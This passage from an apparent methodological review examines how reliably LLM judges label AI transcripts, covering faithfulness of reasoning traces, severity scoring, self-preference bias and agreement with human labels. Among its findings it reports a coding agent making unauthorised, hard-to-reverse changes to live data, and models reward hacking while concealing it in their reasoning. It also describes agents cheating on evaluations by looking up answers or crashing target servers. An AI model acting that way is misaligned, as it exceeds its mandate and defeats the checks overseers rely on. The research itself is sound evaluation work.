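A reader who sees only "the model cheated in 2.88% of runs" can't correct for any of these errors. Under Fiedler's recommendations, the evaluator would state whether the rate is raw or corrected, which correction method was used, how many hand-labelled transcripts went into it, and whether they came from the same model. The sensitivity, the specificity and the final rate all need confidence intervals. The evaluator also needs to state which sources of chance variation the final rate's interval covers, because an interval that reflects only the number of transcripts leaves out the larger uncertainty about the classifier.

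For comparisons, Crayton recommends publishing the four counts of the two-by-two table separately for each condition. Where the budget allows, people should label matched cases from both conditions. The evaluator can then calculate the difference between conditions twice, once from the reference labels and once from the machine labels, and report the gap between the two results. Crayton also advises deciding how large a gap is acceptable before seeing the results. The evaluator has to repeat the check if the prompt, the rubric, the classifier or the set of models changes.

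## Experiments that run different classifiers on the same transcripts

When two classifiers label the same transcripts and produce different rates, the difference must come from the classifiers. Researchers have used this to measure how much a result depends on the choice of classifier. These experiments take little work because nobody has to label the transcripts by hand, but without those labels they can't show which classifier is right.

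### Young's study of faithful reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is faithful if it discloses what influenced the answer. Safety monitors that read traces depend on them being faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces and got three different faithfulness rates.

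The traces came from 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The sycophancy hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. The consistency hint presented it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and the metadata hint put it in a tag that looked like part of the dataset. The grader hint presented it as the answer the grading software expected, and the unethical hint described it as taken from the answer key without permission. Young kept the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, reasoning that a faithful trace would then have to acknowledge the hint.

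The simplest classifier was a pattern matcher that labelled a trace faithful if it contained a phrase such as "Stanford professor" or "answer key database". It labelled 74.4% of traces faithful. A pipeline kept all the pattern matcher's positives and passed the remaining traces to three language models, which decided by majority vote. This raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone on every trace, labelled 69.7% faithful. With this many traces, the sampling error is under one percentage point either way, so chance can't account for the differences.

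| Hint type | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Faithful by pipeline only | Faithful by Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
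| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed more often than the overall gap of 12.9 points suggests. They gave different labels to 2,768 traces, or 27% of the total, but disagreements in opposite directions cancel out when you compare rates. Young describes the two classifiers as nearly agreeing on grader hints because their rates are only 2.9 points apart, yet they labelled 543 of the grader-hint traces (19%) differently.

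On sycophancy hints, the pipeline labelled 883 traces faithful that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet labelled only 2 faithful that the pipeline did not. Kappa was 0.06 because Sonnet applied a much stricter standard. Given how often each classifier labelled a trace faithful, the highest possible kappa was about 0.064. For metadata hints, the highest possible kappa was about 0.79 and the actual value was 0.36, so the classifiers disagreed about which traces were faithful as well as how many.

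The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth under the pipeline (71.9%) to third under Sonnet (81.0%). Qwen therefore led OLMo by 27 points under the pipeline and trailed it by 13 under Sonnet.

Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order. The rank correlation is 0.67, with a wide 95% interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there are only 12 models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, describes the rankings as stable across classifiers. This is true of the bottom two models but hard to reconcile with the changes in Qwen's and OLMo's ranks.

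### How much of the gap is a difference of definition?

According to Young, the classifiers disagree because they measure different constructs. The pattern matcher detects whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet's task was to judge whether the answer depended on it. In one of Young's examples, the model notes in its trace that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The pattern matcher labels the trace faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of the analysis. Young considers both readings defensible.

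This fits the sycophancy hints well. According to Young's breakdown by hint type, the pattern matcher alone labelled 96.8% of those traces faithful, so the pipeline's language models added only about ten more. At least 870 of the 883 disputed traces must contain a matching phrase that Sonnet did not accept as the reason for the answer.

The difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it doesn't explain all the disagreements. The appendix to *Lie to Me* shows that the pipeline's three language models had the same prompt as Sonnet. All four had to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model being tested used it as a reason for its answer. Only the pattern matcher applied the looser definition. Yet Sonnet labelled 722 traces faithful that the pipeline did not. The pattern matcher had found nothing in those traces, and most of the pipeline's language models had judged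 that the hint was not load-bearing. So at least 26% of the 2,768 disagreements have some other cause. Those traces also narrow the headline gap, which would be 19.9 points if the classifiers had agreed on them.

The classifiers may disagree partly because they received different amounts of each trace. Young cut traces to 4,000 characters for the pipeline's language models and to 8,000 for Sonnet, keeping the beginning and the end. Four thousand characters is roughly 1,000 tokens, and the median trace from OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the two models that Sonnet scored higher than the pipeline did, was 3,290 tokens long. Length can't explain all of the disagreement, because OLMo-3-7B wrote even longer traces and the pipeline scored it 23 points higher than Sonnet did. The rest probably comes from language models applying the same definition differently. In one of Young's examples with a metadata hint,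 a trace mentions the "expected format", and Sonnet took this as an allusion to the hint, which could be correct or could read too much into the phrase.

We also can't attribute all of the other 2,046 disagreements to differences in definition. Young's figures for the pattern matcher are inconsistent, averaging 74.4% in the breakdown by model but 81.9% in the breakdown by hint type. The pipeline's language models therefore added about 840 positives if the first average is right, or about 70 if the second is. If they added 840, many of the 2,046 could also be cases where language models disagreed under the same definition. The pattern matcher found a mention and Sonnet found no reliance in somewhere between 44% and 74% of disagreements.

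Sonnet may have made mistakes even in that group. In the professor example, the model had chosen a different answer when there was no hint. If the hint caused the switch, "unfaithful" is the right label, because the trace contains an analysis that reaches the hinted answer but doesn't mention the hint's influence. But the answer might have changed anyway, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Young ran each question only once per model without a hint, so we can't tell from the data how often answers change from run to run.

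Human labels could show how much of the disagreement between the classifiers comes from their different definitions and how much from their errors. People would label a random sample of traces twice, once for whether the trace mentions the hint and once for whether the model relied on it. Comparing the pattern matcher with the first set of labels and Sonnet with the second would give each classifier's error rate under its own definition. Comparing the two sets of labels with each other would show how much the definitions differ. Young does not report this test, or the easier but partial test of rerunning Sonnet with a prompt that asks only whether the trace mentions the hint.

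The right definition depends on the purpose. A monitor that looks for suspicious influences may only need the trace to mention them, but someone who wants to trust the trace as an explanation needs to know what the answer depended on. A human reader also sees only the text, not the computation behind it. *FaithCoT-Bench* is a benchmark for the harder problem of deciding whether a particular trace matches the model's internal reasoning.

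Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure. This is better, but the range is not a confidence interval, and the true rate under either definition could lie outside it. Young also warns against comparing faithfulness rates between papers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young's pipeline gave 94.8% and the Sonnet classifier gave 74.8% for the same model. The classifier is only one possible explanation for the difference between the papers, because Young's hints were more explicit and the company hosting the model may have updated it in the meantime.

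### Severe and lenient judges

Language models can also differ in how severely they score with the same rubric. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as judges, using 2,904 records of coding agents. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, used a language model to insert failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. Each judge then scored how serious the failure was, from 1 to 10.

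In one session, the user had asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token to a shared file, having correctly noted that such tokens are public by design. These are some of the scores:

| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
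| Apollo's reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator who counts every score of 7 or more as a failure would record two failures with GPT-5.5, one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none with the other three. Lowering the threshold to 5 would make Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 match the reference. No threshold would make GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 match it, because each model gave both sessions the same score. Part of the difference in severity is a uniform shift that an evaluator can correct, and part comes from how the models weigh context. Claude models, for instance, often identified a violation correctly but discounted it heavily because the work was local or internal.

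The reference scores came from other language models, which were told what failure had been inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they reviewed by hand, but the data are still better evidence of how judges differ from one another than of how accurate they are.

Judges from the same company tended to make similar errors. Apollo Research subtracted each judge's scores from the reference, and the differences correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no such pattern. Averaging several scores from one model for the same transcript barely improved calibration for most models, because it cancels random variation but not consistent harshness or leniency. Averaging scores from different models worked better. So when two models from one family agree on a label, the second adds little evidence.

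### Conclusions that change with the classifier

A shift in severity may not matter if it is the same for every group being compared. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, give an example where the shift differed between groups. They used three small language models (7 to 13 billion parameters) to label answers from medical chatbots. The labels recorded whether an answer suggested managing symptoms at home, visiting a medical service, or getting tests or seeing a specialist.

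The mean kappa between the models was only 0.118. This low mean was largely due to a Llama-based model that labelled nearly every answer as suggesting both home care and a visit. On the rare label for tests and specialists, that model and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, because both almost always answered no.

OLMo and Qwen agreed better, with a kappa of 0.48 on home care, but their labels led to opposite conclusions about how a patient's writing style affects the advice. OLMo's labels showed one chatbot recommending medical services more often when the patient wrote with little detail than with a lot, while Qwen's labels for the same answers showed the reverse. Both differences were statistically significant.

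The kappa of 0.118 is weak evidence about current classifiers because these models are so small and old. The reversal could also be a rare case, since Liu and colleagues compared many writing styles. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how common such changes are. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models using at least five prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran the regression for each hypothesis with human labels and again with machine labels, and counted how often the conclusion changed.

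GPT-4o did best. Its labels produced a significant effect in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, compared with 8% for labels assigned at random. GPT-4o's labels also missed 32% of the effects that human labels did show and got the direction of another 4% wrong. The study's overall error measure, which gives equal weight to cases with and without an effect, was 31% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. Even on a task where the machine labels had an F1 of 96%, the conclusion was wrong 16% of the time.

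Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion by choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination produced a significant one, and for 68.3% of those with a real effect, at least one combination reversed it. With only the seven best models, a false effect could still be found 69.7% of the time. These figures are less surprising given the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 99% of the time. The 26% for GPT-4o is more troubling because it applies to a researcher who makes one reasonable choice and sticks to it.

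Some of the changed conclusions are minor, since a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a change. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, where the result from human labels had fallen just short of significance. But many errors occurred well away from the threshold. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which makes the tasks easier than usual. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models probably make fewer labelling errors, though the study found diminishing returns from size. The overall error fell only from 37% to 32% between Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

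Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them, to guard against both accidents and deliberate selection.

### Models that label their own family's output

An evaluator may want to use a strong model as the classifier when that model, or a close relative, is among those being tested. If the classifier labels its own family's transcripts more leniently, the comparison can rank the models in the wrong order.

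Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) come closest to testing this for labels in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 judges give yes-or-no verdicts on whether an output met a stated requirement. On two of the benchmarks, a program could check whether the requirement was met, so the correct verdict didn't depend on taste. For each judge, they calculated how often it wrongly marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models.

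On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of other models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models. On an instruction-following benchmark, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On a medical benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on itself than on other models, with a ratio of 0.71, while GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.5. The bias shifted scores on the medical benchmark by up to 10 points out of 100, though the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five language models.

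A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes code may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code, so a ratio of 20 does not prove favouritism. Either cause distorts an evaluation equally, by an amount that depends on the underlying miss rate. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs, and the classifier, which never raises a false alarm, misses 2% of the unrelated model's cheating. If it misses 20 times that share of its own model's cheating (40%), the reported rates are 9.8% for the unrelated model and 6.0% for the classifier's own model. If the ratio is 1.5, they are 9.8% and 9.7%, a difference too small to notice.

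When no program can supply the truth, a judge's bias towards its own model family is hard to measure, because the family may simply have written better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers, with no judge rating its own answers. Measured by how much each judge favoured its own family over others, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. However, these scores mostly tracked answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95.

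It is better to compare different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, the same difference. All four families' answers got more support from their own judge than from the others, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the answers did not shrink the effect, but the human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so they may have missed small differences in quality. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

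In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation, but not when they were only told that the same model had produced it. A classifier that receives a finished transcript in a fresh conversation should avoid that particular problem.

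In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, a majority vote of five models from different families was less biased than the individual models and at least as accurate, but some bias remained. To check for remaining bias, an evaluator can adapt Awuni and colleagues' comparison by having classifiers from several families label the same transcripts and checking whether each one flags its own family's models less often than the others do.

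## Studies that compare machine labels with human labels

Running several classifiers on the same transcripts, as Young did, shows how much the choice of classifier matters but not which one is right. To find that out, people have to read the transcripts too. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) asked native speakers of eleven languages to read transcripts that a classifier had labelled. They disagreed with the classifier about half the time on the most important label, and Beesetty then investigated why.

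### When the order of the tests decides the result

Beesetty studied the errors language models make in school mathematics. Twelve models each attempted 22 word problems, built from only eight templates, with each problem given in nine languages. This produced 2,316 usable records, including 1,546 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the records. Given the question, the correct answer and the model's output, it judged whether the answer was right and looked for evidence of three types of failure.

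Beesetty was mainly interested in "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies something it needs, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. In "Reasoning Drift", the early steps are right and a later mistake makes the rest wrong. A solution that identifies the changing rate but drops it in step five fits both descriptions. The third type was broken formatting, and failures that fitted none of the three went into a leftover category. The classifier found evidence for more than one type in 50.1% of failures, nearly all of which combined Collapse and Drift.

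Beesetty's program gave each failure a single label by testing for the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but Drift was the most common in eleven of them when the program started with Drift. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although the classifier's evidence stayed the same. The higher figure is the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, and the lower one is the share with evidence of Collapse only.

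Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the classifier, was the only model whose result didn't change. Only 10.9% of its failures fitted more than one type, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Its failures may be easier to categorise, or it may classify ambiguous failures differently when they are its own. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the most common failure and instead reported the share of each model's failures that showed any evidence of Collapse. This removes the effect of the order, but the figure's accuracy still depends on the quality of the classifier's evidence.

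### Agreement about the answer but not the reason

One native speaker per language then read a sample of the transcripts, 179 in total. Beesetty asked them to judge whether each final answer was correct. If it was wrong, they also had to decide whether the model had spotted something important and later forgotten it or used it wrongly. The speakers did not see the classifier's labels or the name of the category.

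On correctness, the readers and the classifier agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.932. On Collapse, kappa was 0.093. These are the counts for the 142 answers that the readers judged wrong:

| | Readers: Collapse | Readers: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Classifier: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The classifier and the readers agreed on 72 of 142 failures, or 50.7%, when chance alone would give 45.7%. The classifier marked Collapse in 66% of these failures, and the readers marked it in 37%.

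Low agreement between the classifier and the first group of readers could mean that people can't apply the category consistently, or that they can and the classifier doesn't. To find out which, Beesetty recruited a second native speaker for each language to label the same 142 transcripts without seeing the first reader's answers. The second group answered "unclear" for 21 of them. On the other 121, the two groups of readers had a kappa of 0.659 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.79), while neither group's kappa with the classifier was above 0.094. Counting every "unclear" as a yes lowers the kappa between the groups to 0.467, which is still far higher than either group's kappa with the classifier. So people could apply the category fairly consistently, but the classifier was measuring something else.

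Adding a second model would not have revealed this. When given the classifier's prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed somewhat with the classifier (kappa 0.333) but hardly at all with the readers (kappa 0.064 and 0.090).

### The same model with the readers' instructions

Beesetty next gave Claude Sonnet 5 the exact instructions the readers had received. The model gave a definite answer on 106 of the 121 transcripts. On those, its kappa with the second group of readers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the level of agreement between people. The kappa between its new and earlier labels was only 0.197. The model could already do the task, and most of the disagreement had come from the earlier prompt.

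The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt counted details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the readers' version counted only those it had noticed. The original prompt also told the classifier to search every transcript for every type of failure, which may encourage it to find some, whereas the readers answered one yes-or-no question. The readers also had a worked example but, unlike the classifier, no instruction to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

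The worked example also raises a doubt about the good result. Both groups of readers and the rerun model saw the same unusually clear case of Collapse, and they may have agreed because it led them all to the same narrow reading. The kappas of about 0.65 show that people and the model can follow these instructions consistently, but a different example might have produced different labels.

### A missing phrase in two translations

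The classifier found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of readers. Beesetty traced most of the excess to two closely related problems. The classifier found Collapse 4.18 times as often as the readers on those two problems, and 1.17 times as often on everything else.

In the English version, a character called Ibrahim has dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots". The correct answer, 89%, counts all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies as spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a careful reading gives 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The classifier attributed 27 of the 32 sampled transcripts to Collapse, while the two groups of readers attributed only 4 and 8 to it. One reader wrote, without prompting, that the model had included Ibrahim's puppies in the total but counted none of them as spotted, because the text didn't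 mention spots.

If Beesetty had published the overall figure, a translation error would have looked like a tendency of language models to over-diagnose. An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation had missed the error because no numbers were missing.

The faulty translations don't explain why the classifier and the readers disagreed about individual transcripts. Leaving out both problems raises kappa only to 0.180, although the classifier's overall rate (56.5%) is then fairly close to the readers' (48.2%). An interim sample from the first six languages gave even closer rates, 62.1% and 58.6%, partly because the readers who replied first spoke the languages in which the models did best.

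The study is small, with one reader per language in each group, and it tests one invented category on school mathematics, so we can't infer from it how often other classifiers fail in this way. It shows that a low kappa can come from the category, the prompt or the test questions, and that a single comparison with one set of human labels isn't enough to identify the cause.

### The case for machine labels

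Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that evaluators are too quick to treat a model's disagreement with a person as the model's mistake. They took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning, from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 random texts from each study, all using the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases with each other, because the models would not have benefited from the discussion.

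They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. The results divide into the seven tasks on which people agreed most and the seven on which they agreed least:

| | Higher-agreement tasks | Lower-agreement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the people, excluding the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
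| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' raw agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The last two rows are the main evidence that the models were not simply poor at the task. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people, whereas poor models would make many mistakes on easy texts too. Even subject experts found these texts divisive. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models nearly all gave the same label, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided.

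For one task, the researchers also rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and for several models, alpha with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

This fits Beesetty's results better than it first appears. The people and models in the political science study always had the same instructions, but Beesetty's classifier and readers at first did not. Once they had the same instructions, the classifier agreed with the readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another.

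The human standard may have been too low, because the three people were the researchers themselves and had not trained together. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably agree more. They repeated the comparison on three datasets with the original experts' detailed instructions, and the best models still compared well with the human annotators. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original annotators at an alpha of about 0.44, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.45.

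A more serious limitation is that agreement, like pooled accuracy, doesn't show the direction of errors. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled 491 episodes in which a coding model had cheated, deciding whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cheat or concealed it. A person labelled 150 of the same episodes. The kappa between GPT-5.5 and the person was 0.699, which many researchers would accept, but GPT-5.5 called 35.4% of its episodes deceptive, compared with 24.0% for the person. The different samples don't explain the gap, since the published agreement figures imply that GPT-5.5's rate on the shared 150 was also about 35%. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main results because it agreed better with the person.

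Nakamura and colleagues also suggest reporting a range when some texts remain arguable after the instructions are as clear as possible. The evaluator calculates the rate twice, counting all the arguable cases first as "no" and then as "yes". If a model clearly cheated in 4% of runs and arguably cheated in another 3%, the reported rate is 4% to 7%. To avoid reading every text, the evaluator can use disagreement among several models to estimate which cases are arguable, and correct that estimate with a random sample that people have read.

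### Models that agree with one another and not with people

Disagreement among models is a useful warning, but their agreement does not prove that their labels are correct. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Validity* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model read 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring sessions and decided why the student had gone wrong. The choices included a slip in the working, the wrong operation, a gap in the student's understanding, and "not applicable" for extracts with too little evidence to tell. Two researchers, who did not see the models' labels, labelled the same extracts and settled their disagreements by discussion.

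| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the researchers' final labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Pairs of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| The models' majority vote with the researchers' final labels | 0.568 |

The high agreement between models could come from a shared bias, but models may also just be more consistent than people, whose occasional labelling mistakes lower their agreement with everyone. Consistency wouldn't explain the pattern of the models' errors, though. Whatever label the researchers gave, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in understanding. They did this 61% of the time when the researchers' label was a slip in working, though there were only six such extracts. They also used "not applicable" for 9% or 10% of extracts, compared with the researchers' 21%. In one extract the student's answer breaks off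 partway through a division, so nobody can know what it was, but all three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding.

An evaluator who asked people to check only the cases on which the models disagreed would have missed that extract. Taking a vote among the three models doesn't help either, because they lean in the same direction. The 100 extracts were chosen to include many hard ones, so the kappas probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary sessions.

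Other researchers have calculated how much evidence a panel of models really provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was lower, at 0.206, and ten judges were worth 3.5.

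*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, and two models then judged whether each agent had cheated. Agreement between the two models had a kappa of 0.872. People also labelled some of the hardest runs. The models agreed with each other on 23 of these, and the human label differed from theirs in 5. This sample is too small and selective to give an error rate, but it shows that two models can agree with each other and still differ from a careful reader.

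### Plain facts and interpretations

Agreement also varies widely between labels within a single study. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 labelled each of ChatGPT's replies for eight behaviours, such as flattery, pushback and referrals to outside help.

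*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 64 replies to users describing psychosis. The table also includes results from two other 2026 papers. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, people and a panel of models labelled models' responses as permissive or not. In *AlphaDiana*, they labelled the errors in 60 failed agent runs.

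| Study | Label | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Refers the user to help | 0.73 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Reinforces a delusion | 0.48 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Gives harmful advice | 0.13 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Reese and colleagues | Seven safety criteria together | 0.80 | 0.75 (best model) |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | Permissive response | 0.68 | 0.71 and 0.81 |
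| *AlphaDiana* | 17 types of error | 0.47 | 0.54 |

People and models both label well when the text gives a clear answer. In Reese and colleagues' study, the best model matched the human consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. On whether a reply "embellishes" a delusion, however, a majority vote of three models reached a kappa of only 0.34. Averaging over many labels hides these differences, so the overall kappa may be good even when agreement is poor on the label an evaluator cares about.

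In several rows, the machine agrees with each person better than the people agree with each other. We would expect this if people make independent mistakes. If two people each give the right label 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A machine that is right 90% of the time will agree with each of them in 74%. The machine is more accurate in this example, but the same figures could arise if all three relied on the same misleading clue. For harmful advice, the machine's agreement with people (0.20) is higher than the people's agreement with each other (0.13), but both are poor.

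The chatbot audit's main conclusions didn't depend on the grader. ChatGPT-4o behaved worse than ChatGPT-5 in the ordinary chat window according to both assistants' scores and GPT-5's. The assistants' scores showed about three times as much bad behaviour per reply, and a difference that large can remain detectable despite a lot of inconsistent labelling. The same labels could not support a claim that one model gives slightly more harmful advice than another.

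### What agreement with people can establish

If at least two people independently label a random sample using the classifier's instructions, and they agree with each other and with the classifier, the evaluator has good evidence that the classifier applies the rubric as people do. The evaluator can then also use the human labels to correct the reported rate. The agreement doesn't show that the rubric describes the right behaviour, because everyone used the same definition.

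Low agreement between a model and a person is hard to interpret when only one person has labelled the data. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and a model labelled what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. Their agreement on "reasoning" was low (kappa 0.14), with the model marking it in 18 steps and the person in 8. The model may have been wrong, or "reasoning" may be too vague a label to apply consistently. A second human labeller would have helped to distinguish these explanations, as in Beesetty's study.

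When people disagree even with clear instructions, their labels can't show that a classifier is accurate. Settling each case by discussion produces a single reference label but doesn't remove the doubt about it. Reporting a range, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, reflects that doubt better, though the range may be too wide to be useful for a rare behaviour.

When transcripts are long, labellers can also agree and all be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 long runs contain cheating, and in 15 of those the only evidence is one command deep in the log, the human reader and the classifier might both miss those 15. If they label everything else correctly, kappa is a perfect 1, but the reported cheating rate is 3.5% instead of 5%. Statistical corrections for classifier error won't change that rate, because they assume the human labels are right.

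Some common ways of making long transcripts manageable to read increase this risk. Failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, so a language model first suggested where the errors might be, and one person per run checked, corrected or rejected the suggestions. The researchers sensibly chose a model that they were not testing, but a person who starts from a list of suspicious passages is still less likely to find an error that isn't on it. Shortening the transcript can also remove text that readers need. Beesetty's readers and classifier disagreed in only four cases about whether an answer was correct, and in two of them the readers' copy had been cut before the final answer.

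Other behaviour leaves too little evidence in the transcript for even a careful reader to label it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that was sometimes wrong. In one run, it returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without comment. A reader can see that the agent didn't use the calculator's answer, but can't tell whether it noticed the error or had ignored the calculator altogether.

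A measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's reading can expose mistakes that people and models share. For *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a software-engineering background read 40 agent runs, without knowing which had failed, and marked where any went wrong. The researchers compared these marks with the agent's measured chance of success at each point. The person avoided flagging successful runs, but most marks fell where the agent's chances had already dropped or were not changing. The language models' marks had the same fault, so comparing them only with the person's marks would not have revealed it.

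## How evaluators and AI companies use automated transcript review

The last two sections covered research on how well classifiers work. Evaluators mainly use classifiers to answer other questions, such as whether a benchmark score is genuine or how often agents mislead their users. Most evaluators publish much less about how often the labels are wrong.

### CAISI's search for cheating

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, and in 2025 it searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up, define cheating as exploiting a gap between the skill a task is meant to measure and how the task was built, so that the result no longer measures that skill. For example, an agent might look up the answer online, or pass a hacking task by overloading the target server until it crashes.

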